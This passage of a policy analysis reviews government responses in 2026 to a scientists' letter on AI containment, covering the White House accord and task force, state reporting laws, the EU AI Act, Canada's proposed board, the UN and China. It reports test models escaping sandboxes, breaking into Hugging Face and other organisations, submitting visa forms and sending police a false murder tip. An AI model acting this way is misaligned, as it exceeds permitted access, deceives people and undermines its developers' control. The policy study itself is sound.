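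*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four voluntary steps. Among other things, each company would introduce "robust internal controls" and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked. A committee of its board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, the part closest to containment.

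The accord has no formal means of enforcement and sets no fines, though a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". It leaves room to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, and Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

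Outside auditors could help with containment if they checked network connections before hacking exercises, though much depends on what a company lets them see. OpenAI, for example, had chosen which dates METR could review after the Hugging Face break-in.

The accord also binds only the companies that signed it. Irregular, the testing firm linked to incidents at four of the six, did not sign, although the scientists addressed testers as well as developers. An auditor who reports to one company's board does not create a common standard or a shared record of failures, so Meta would not necessarily learn from a mistake at Google.

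### Federal demands for incident reports

On 9 October, four days before the letter, the administration took a much firmer tone. The leaders of its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that reporting incidents to the government and fixing them "is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The rule applies to all AI companies, whether or not they signed the accord.

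Anthropic had prompted this by telling the State Department that one of its test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked anything. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

Whether companies must report cases like these depends on how an incident is defined. A model that fills in a public form during a test has acted on the real world, which looks like a containment failure, but it has not broken into anything. Anthropic could therefore dispute whether this was a "security incident" of the kind the scientists wanted companies to report. The task force avoided this problem by demanding that companies disclose "incidents involving their models", with no mention of hacking or harm. Google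 would have found it hard to withhold its three intrusions under that rule.

The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The administration had already asked for more than the scientists, who did not ask companies to warn the organisations that their models had entered and were content for the public to hear "eventually".

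The task force's statement cites no law to back up its demand, and Curi and colleagues point out that it does not explain what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The statement also contains no plan for a permanent record, so a company could comply by telephoning an official, and developers elsewhere would learn nothing.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, two days after the letter. It adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". A recommendation on sandboxes would naturally belong under the last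 of these.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force's members divided the work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, will build a system for AI labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

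The task force would very probably have met and taken up reporting even without the scientists' letter, because it already had leaders and had demanded incident reports before the letter came out.

On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). If he finishes them, the United States will have something like a domestic version of the scientists' third recommendation, on reporting containment failures. It is unclear whether anyone outside the government would see the reports.

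The task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such reports would help with a weakness in the scientists' plan, which relies on developers to notice their own failures. Hugging Face, for example, caught the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own. But the organisations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing, so victims' reports would not reveal every failure.

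Constantin adds that the main law protecting companies that share such information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December. The act shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. Without it, a company's lawyers might well advise against sharing anything, just as the task force was trying to encourage sharing.

The administration was less open about its own part in testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the federal AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for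 Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

An unpublished framework may still improve testing, and a line to the White House may get a warning to the right person faster. But neither helps outsiders hold anyone to account, which was one of the scientists' two reasons for wanting a public record.

In Congress, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the cybersecurity threats that AI creates, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They addressed Clayton as chair of the task force, so they must have written after his appointment, which came after the accord. They may have written before or after the scientists did, and the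 committee's summary of their letter does not mention the scientists. Senator Blunt Rochester had asked for containment requirements and disclosure rules in August, two months before the scientists' letter.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws with real legal force on incident reporting. All of them did so before the scientists wrote.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with a very large amount of computation. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

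The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, which the law describes as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

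Few of the 2026 intrusions would clearly qualify under the law. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The most likely exception is the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents got around their sandbox during a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that finding a flaw in a package service is not deception. The intrusions by Claude and Gemini, where the testers had left the connection open, would probably fall outside the law, though they were obvious containment failures.

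California's reports are not public either. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to produce an anonymised annual summary. Google knew about its intrusions in July. If SB 53 had covered them, the state would have learned of them in August, but the public would still not have known until The Wall Street Journal reported them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers report to the state, which has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but because New York modelled its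 law on California's, companies will not necessarily have many more incidents to report.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits may matter more for containment than any deadline, since an auditor could insist that companies search their old test records, as Anthropic did with its own.

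| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom, and how soon | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists' letter | Not stated, presumably developers, deployers and testers | Security incidents involving containment failure | International body, no deadline | "Eventually" |
| Task force's demand | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Federal government, immediately | Demanded of Anthropic, unclear for others |
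| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, mostly with death, injury or catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state, 72 hours | Yearly report by the oversight office |

The states set deadlines and fines, which the scientists left out. The scientists' definition is better for the problem they were writing about because it includes containment failures in which the model does no damage. A harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a disastrous one, and the next developer needs to know about it just as much.

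A state law can easily be enforced against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California, but it has little force against a developer in China that does no business in the state. It also puts the reporting duty on developers, so a contractor such as Irregular would not have to report a misconfigured test, and the state might not learn of it unless the contractor's client reported it.

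The state and federal efforts may eventually merge. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. The standards Michael is writing might qualify, but only if companies had to follow them.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models to find out what they can do and how people could misuse them. The institute grew out of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Its tests are most useful before a model is released, when the developer can still change it, but the institute depends on American companies for access.

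That arrangement proved fragile in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Citing Politico, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

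The block lasted a little over two weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models early without getting into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety.

The episode bears on the scientists' proposal because an international containment body would need information from the same American companies. A White House that could stop models from reaching a close ally with a single request could also stop reports of containment failures. The quick reversal is more encouraging, but the institute still depends on American goodwill as much as it did before.

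Early access would also not give the institute the job that the scientists wanted the new body to do. The institute tests what a model can do, and it can examine a model thoroughly without learning whether the developer's computers have a weakness, such as a flaw in OpenAI's package service or a cable that a contractor has left plugged in. Knowing how well a model hacks does help a developer decide how strong the sandbox must be, and the institute's findings could also help settle which models count as "cyber-capable".

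The scientists' first recommendation also applies to the institute, because it tests powerful models. If the institute gives them hacking exercises, it needs a secure sandbox as much as Irregular does.

No British minister is known to have replied to the letter. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation. Kommersant described the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as trying to make Britain a world leader in regulating AI. So the government was already sympathetic to much of what the scientists wanted, and would have been an obvious candidate to endorse their proposal for an international body.

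### Does the EU's AI Act cover an escape from a test?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Reuters repeated the remark in its story on the scientists, but the EU already held this position. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) had reported it on 6 October, and in mid-September a European Commission spokesperson had said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

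Virkkunen argued that the law does not go out of date when the technology changes, because it covers the whole life of a model and requires continued monitoring. In late August the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese ones, for details of their safety and security measures, and she was assessing the answers (Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026)).

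Virkkunen sounded more worried in another interview from about the same time. According to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026), she told European Newsroom that without proper safeguards there was a risk of very serious incidents. She pointed to agents that had got out of their sandboxes and said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate. She also called for international rules, which she said the G7 and G20 countries had already discussed. She therefore agrees with the scientists more than the Reuters story suggests, although she considers the Act good enough for Europe.

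Even the claim about Europe is open to doubt. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that may pose "systemic risks", including loss of control and cyber offence. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

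The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's, but a harmless intrusion such as Google's might still not meet it. Claude's copying of a company's live data might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the data were personal and European.

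A voluntary code of practice fills much of this gap. It commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused to when it came out in 2025. A company can comply with the Act by other means if it shows that they are adequate, and the five-day deadline then does not bind it directly.

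The bigger difficulty is with models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a sandbox exercise was ordinary pre-market testing and that nobody had planned for it to reach the real world. The Commission takes a much stricter view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports it as saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement".

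The Commission has applied this view to at least one escape. In May, models from OpenAI got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the Act required. So in the Commission's opinion, an accident in testing can trigger the reporting duty. But the duty achieved little in this case, since OpenAI did not report the escape and the public learned about it from journalists.

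The Commission could do little to enforce the rule in May. The duties had applied since 2025, but only on 2 August 2026 did the Commission gain the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explained. The intrusions at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude and Gemini entered also came before that date, so a similar failure today would be a fairer test of Virkkunen's claim.

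Even the new powers are poorly suited to some of these incidents. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Such a request could hurt OpenAI if it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but it would have little effect on the stronger research model involved in the same attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

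Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, sees less of a legal problem. He said the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations and require companies to reduce risks, but that it needs more political support, money and technical expertise. Benifei may be right that the law provides strong tools for released models, and Gori may also be right that a court might not let the AI Office use all of them on unreleased models.

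Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators clarify what measures they could require after an incident, potentially including restrictions on a model's internet access until the developer had solved the safety problem. Such restrictions would be very close to a compulsory air gap, and he suggested them three weeks before the scientists asked for a voluntary one. His would follow a failure, whereas the scientists wanted models offline from the beginning.

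Fines may also be smaller than the coverage of Virkkunen's interview suggests. The Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is still a very large sum for Google or Meta. Reuters wrote that the Commission's requests for information could lead to fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the Act reserves that figure for banned uses of AI.

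The Act also does not provide the public record the scientists wanted. Companies report to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information and has no general duty to publish the reports. Virkkunen's confidence is therefore reasonable about the Act's written duties but excessive about enforcement before release, and the Act does nothing to make companies answer to the public for a containment failure.

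### Brussels and Dublin after the letter

The day after the letter, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The investigation will probably do more than any interview to settle whether Virkkunen was right. If the Commission fines a company over an unreleased model and the courts uphold the fine, the doubts about whether the Act covers testing will largely disappear.

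Nothing suggests that the scientists' letter prompted the investigation. The Commission had been asking companies about their security since August, and officials are unlikely to have read the letter on Tuesday and opened a case by Wednesday morning.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the letter's signatories, spoke to the EU's leaders in person. The heads of the 27 member states met in Dublin on 13 November for what Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) called their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI. Hinton was due to join them for the part on safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider effects on society. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists two people briefing the leaders, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral.

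Hinton could have used the occasion to argue for air gaps and a containment body, but there is no public sign that he did or that the leaders discussed either proposal. They may have invited him because of the letter, or because he is the most famous person to warn about AI.

The decisions in Dublin were mainly about money. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported plans for seven very large computing centres costing around €30 billion, and an estimate by Commission president Ursula von der Leyen that technological independence would take at least €500 billion. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. The American task force's 120 days run out that same month, so the EU and the United States may then have to say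 more precisely what they expect of a company whose model escapes.

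## The international body: Canada's proposal, the G7, the United Nations and China

Scientists had been asking for an international body on AI safety for years before the October letter. In September 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice and warned, in a statement supported by Hinton and Bengio, that losing control of advanced AI systems could be catastrophic for everyone. They called for a body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that every country took a minimum set of precautions, such as registering advanced models.

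The Venice meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. Governments signed one of them, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in 1963, six years after the first Pugwash conference.

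The idea of an international body predated Venice. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues) suggested an organisation that would inform policymakers and the public about AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was a co-author. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) sorts the possible tasks of international institutions into four models, one of which is an organisation that sets standards for advanced AI, helps countries apply them and possibly monitors compliance. Trager developed these models in a 2023 paper with several co-authors, including Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who both signed the October 2026 letter. The containment body is a narrower version of the standard-setting organisation, with a record of failures added.

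In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, again including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviour that no country would allow. Their examples included the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to hack critical infrastructure. Governments are very unlikely to meet that deadline, because in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking them to agree on a framework within a year.

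### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's government began promoting a new body about four weeks before the letter. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke in favour of a worldwide "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the global financial system and recommend remedies. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

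Members of the Financial Stability Board, including the United States and China, agree to put common standards into their own rules and let one another review the results. The board cannot order a bank or a government to do anything. A similar body for AI would be fairly easy to create because no government would have to give up any authority, but governments could ignore recommendations they disliked.

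Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, took the proposal to other countries. He discussed AI safety with G20 members on 18 September, and on 22 September he talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. Le Journal de Joliette's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026), a longer French version of the same Canadian Press story, adds that the board would make sure models were fit for their function. This already went well beyond Carney's comparison to the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine a bank's new products before customers can buy them.

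Canada's proposal also grew out of a different fear than the one behind the scientists' letter. Le Journal de Joliette links it to a former AI researcher's warning about human extinction, after which the heads of some of the largest AI companies said development should slow down. The October signatories avoided both subjects, which may make their proposal easier for a sceptical government to accept than Canada's.

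It is hard to tell how much support Canada had in the G7, because the only accounts of the talks come from Solomon. According to the French headline, the G7 was working to set up the body, but according to the article beneath it, nobody had yet created or announced such an institution. The English headline said only that a minister said he was working with the G7. On 23 September Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The word "advocating" suggests that he was still trying to persuade some of them.

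The G7 had already issued a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 that encourages AI developers to share information about incidents, but the public still waited months to hear about several of the 2026 intrusions. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. The name suggests an arrangement among friendly countries, which would be quicker to agree on than a worldwide body but would probably leave out China.

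Solomon described the board in more detail on 30 September. According to Nichols's summary, it would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include ways to report incidents. Nichols concluded that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works".

### How the board differs from the containment body

That conclusion is only partly right, because the two bodies overlap mainly on incident reporting. The table compares Solomon's outline with the proposal in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*.

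| Function | Containment body | Technology stability board |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Standards for containing models, including under test | Would regulate testing, details unclear |
| Evaluating models | No stated role | Would evaluate models before release |
| Release | Standards for giving models more access outside the sandbox | Would regulate release |
| Incident reporting | Every security incident involving containment failure | Some form of reporting, scope unclear |
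| Publication of incidents | "Eventually" | Unclear |
| Source of its authority | Not stated | Unclear |

Canada's proposal goes furthest on the release of models. A board with a real say over release could delay or block a dangerous model, whereas the scientists would leave that decision to the developer. This power would matter most for open-weight models, because the containment body would have little influence over them once they were released.

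However, a check before release could easily come too late to prevent the kind of accident that prompted the letter, because the confirmed intrusions of 2026 happened during tests. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a board that waited for companies to submit finished products would never have seen it. "Regulating testing" could fill this gap if it included rules for sandboxes and someone to check that companies follow them, but it could also mean only agreeing on which tests a model must pass.

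Fitness for function is also a poor guide to containment. A model built to find security flaws is doing its job when it breaks into a machine, so an evaluator could reasonably approve it. Containment depends on whether the model can reach machines it isn't meant to break into, and the developer's network mostly determines that.

Canada could adopt the scientists' idea most easily in incident reporting. But if Solomon's board asked only for reports of incidents that caused serious harm, it would miss intrusions like Google's. The board would also need a rule on publication, because companies could comply with a confidential reporting system without telling the public anything.

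The two bodies could work together quite well. In finance, specialist committees such as the Basel Committee for banks write most of the detailed rules, while the Financial Stability Board coordinates the committees and checks whether countries apply the rules. Similarly, a containment body of AI and security experts could set standards for sandboxes, and governments on a technology stability board could put those standards into effect. Neither Solomon nor the scientists are known to have suggested this, but it would give the scientists the government backing that their letter does not explain how to get.

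Canada proposed the board before the letter was published, so the board was not a reply to it. Solomon's remark in the Canadian Press story on the letter also dated from September, and it is unclear whether he has since answered the scientists directly. The letter did give Canada's proposal some unplanned support from nearly 70 Canadian signatories.

### The United Nations in September

World leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly the same week that Solomon spoke to the G7. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict controls on AI, lists what they did about the technology. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of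 AI.

In his farewell address to the leaders on Tuesday, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish President Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Trump gave his speech on the day of Solomon's talks with the G7. The speech is the most serious obstacle to both the technology stability board and the containment body, because all four companies that admitted to containment failures are American. Other governments could set up a body without the United States, and American companies could report to it voluntarily. But Britain briefly lost early access to models later that month, which showed how easily the White House could stop the companies from cooperating.

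Trump may have had in mind a world regulator that could stop an American company from releasing a model. He would object far less to a group of experts who write advice on sandboxes and keep a list of accidents, so the scientists' proposal has a better chance in Washington than Canada's, unless people call it a regulator, as some of the press did.

Three weeks before the scientists' letter, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue) briefed the UN Security Council. They all called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, even though models from one of their companies had broken into another. The scientists' requests were close to the last two. The executives are not reported to have asked for air gaps or a new organisation.

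Six days after the briefing, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord. The companies may see promising self-regulation at home as compatible with wanting common international rules. Such rules would also benefit them commercially if rivals that take fewer precautions had to follow them.

The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents this session as unprecedented. France's foreign minister was still reflecting on it at the end of October. The Council is not known to have made any binding decision afterwards.

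### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The UN already has two AI bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued the warning about safeguards, has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. They publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

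The panel could help with part of the containment body's work, such as comparing the sandboxes that failed in 2026 and explaining which methods had the best evidence. But it has no power to inspect a laboratory or require a company to report an escape. It depends on information that companies and governments choose to release, and that information was missing while Google left its intrusions undisclosed. The Dialogue can draw attention to the subject but cannot settle it, because nobody has to act on what the participants say.

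The General Assembly could set up and fund a containment body by resolution. It could not oblige companies or member states to report to that body, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. A duty to report, which is the only thing the scientists say organisations "must" do, would therefore probably need a treaty or matching national laws.

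Some people think governments do not need to wait for a new body. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks is "already in our hands". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but wanted every country to act immediately. He proposed licences that companies would need before developing a model and again before releasing it, legal liability that could extend to executives, and a halt to the most dangerous lines of research. He also proposed that countries bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

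A large market such as the EU could apply Aguirre's last measure alone, which is a practical advantage over a treaty, and any company that wanted to sell there would have to comply wherever it was based. Licensing before development would also cover unreleased models, provided the company trained them in the country that granted the licences. Most models are trained in the United States or China, and other governments could only threaten a company's sales. National measures also would not ensure that a developer in one country learned from a sandbox failure in another, which is the best argument for a shared record.

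### The Barbados summit

Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about "serious incidents and near misses" so countries could learn from one another.

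This is close to the scientists' reason for wanting a record of failures, though his categories differ from theirs. "Near misses" would include a model's failed attempt to leave its sandbox, which is not a containment failure but could show a developer where the weak point is. But "serious" could exclude a successful escape that did no damage. A record that combined the two definitions would be more useful than either, although companies would have much more to report.

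In asking for independent oversight, Guterres went further than the scientists, to whom Reuters had wrongly attributed the same demand.

The UN chief called for a framework, which does not have to include a new organisation. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Governments could put these in a short document and leave existing agencies to carry them out. This would be quicker than founding an organisation, but someone would still have to keep the record of incidents.

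The timetable is weak because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to hold governments to a deadline they have not accepted. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also notes that AI industry leaders still disagree about whether to slow down.

The summit's priorities were rather different from the scientists'. Its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said each country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms".

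Those words could make it harder for a body to set common standards, since a government might take them as permission to set its own rules for sandboxes. The two aims are compatible if the body helps poorer countries test models safely, for example by providing a shared, secure testing environment. Such help would also give those countries a reason to join, because a country with no AI developers of its own gains little from rules for developers beyond protection from possible harm.

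Mottley added that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The 22 countries' September declaration had the same aim. Neither Mottley nor Guterres is reported to have mentioned the scientists' letter, which came before the Barbados meeting.

### Canada's call for speed in December

On 3 December Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent. Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) presents this as the Canadian government's view. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Carney and Solomon had both been promoting the board internationally.

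Solomon's emphasis on cybersecurity brought him a little closer to the scientists' position. Reports on the board in September had focused on warnings that AI might kill everyone, and a board created for that reason could easily have treated sandboxes as a minor detail. But the change may not mean much, because a minister speaking at a cybersecurity conference would naturally mention cybersecurity.

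His statement also shows that the board did not yet exist, more than ten weeks after Carney first supported the idea. Canada does not seem to have published a founding text, budget, list of members or starting date, although governments often negotiate these in private. Solomon had also not publicly named any other G7 country as a supporter.

Governments can act quickly when they agree that they need to. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board less than five months after its leaders first met to discuss the financial crisis. It had the advantage of expanding a forum of financial officials that had existed since 1999. The closest thing to such a forum for AI is the network of government AI safety institutes that formed in 2024. Canada, Britain and the United States all joined it, so Canada could propose turning it into the technology stability board instead of creating a new body, although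 China was not among the network's founding members.

### China and Bengio's argument

China's government has supported the idea of an international AI institution since at least October 2023, when it backed UN discussions about creating one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. China presented that organisation largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, so it has more in common with the Barbados summit than with the scientists' register of escapes.

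On 8 December, Euronews' *La Chine appelle à un cadre mondial de régulation pour la sécurité* (2026) reported that China was calling for a global regulatory framework for AI safety, similar to what Guterres had asked for two weeks earlier. Supporting a framework does not commit China to Canada's board, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials have taken a position on the scientists' containment body.

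The choice of forum could decide whether China takes part. China is not in the G7 and would have little reason to accept standards written without it. It does belong to the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, and it has a veto in the Security Council. Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board therefore suggests a wider membership than Solomon's talks with the G7 do. Starting with the G7 would be faster, and Canada could invite others later, but by then the founding members would have settled most of the rules.

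Bengio has long argued that an agreement on AI safety has to include China. If people lose control of a dangerous model, where it was developed matters little to the victims. Fear of falling behind also gives each side a reason to reject limits that its rival does not accept. Bengio nevertheless thinks both governments share an interest in a deal, since neither would gain from a disaster that harmed everyone. Because they do not trust each other, he wants an agreement to include ways to verify that both comply.

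The argument is very strong for limits on how fast companies develop AI, because a slowdown by one side alone would give the other an advantage. It is weaker for containment, because a company that runs its hacking tests on a closed network gives up some convenience but can still build the same model, and it also protects itself from lawsuits and embarrassment. American companies could adopt common rules for sandboxes without waiting for Chinese companies, as OpenAI in effect did when it took its frontier training offline in October.

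A body made up of the United States and its allies, without China, could have recorded every confirmed intrusion before the letter, because each involved a model from an American company. The absence of Chinese cases may only mean that no Chinese company has looked for such failures or admitted to them. A purely Western register would make that difference in openness worse, because American companies would publish their mistakes but learn nothing from those of Chinese companies.

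China matters more for open-weight models. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese company's open-weight model, which an attacker could use just as easily. If Canada's board evaluated only Western models before release, users anywhere could still download an unevaluated Chinese one. In this respect, Canada's stronger proposal depends more on China than the scientists' proposal does.

Verification would be difficult in either case. Inspectors who examined a company's sandbox might learn a lot about its models, which neither the United States nor China would welcome. Reports of escapes would reveal less, especially if a company could describe the weakness without identifying its systems. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar reporting in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when both signed a convention on nuclear accidents. It requires countries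 to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, but does not give anyone the right to inspect a reactor.
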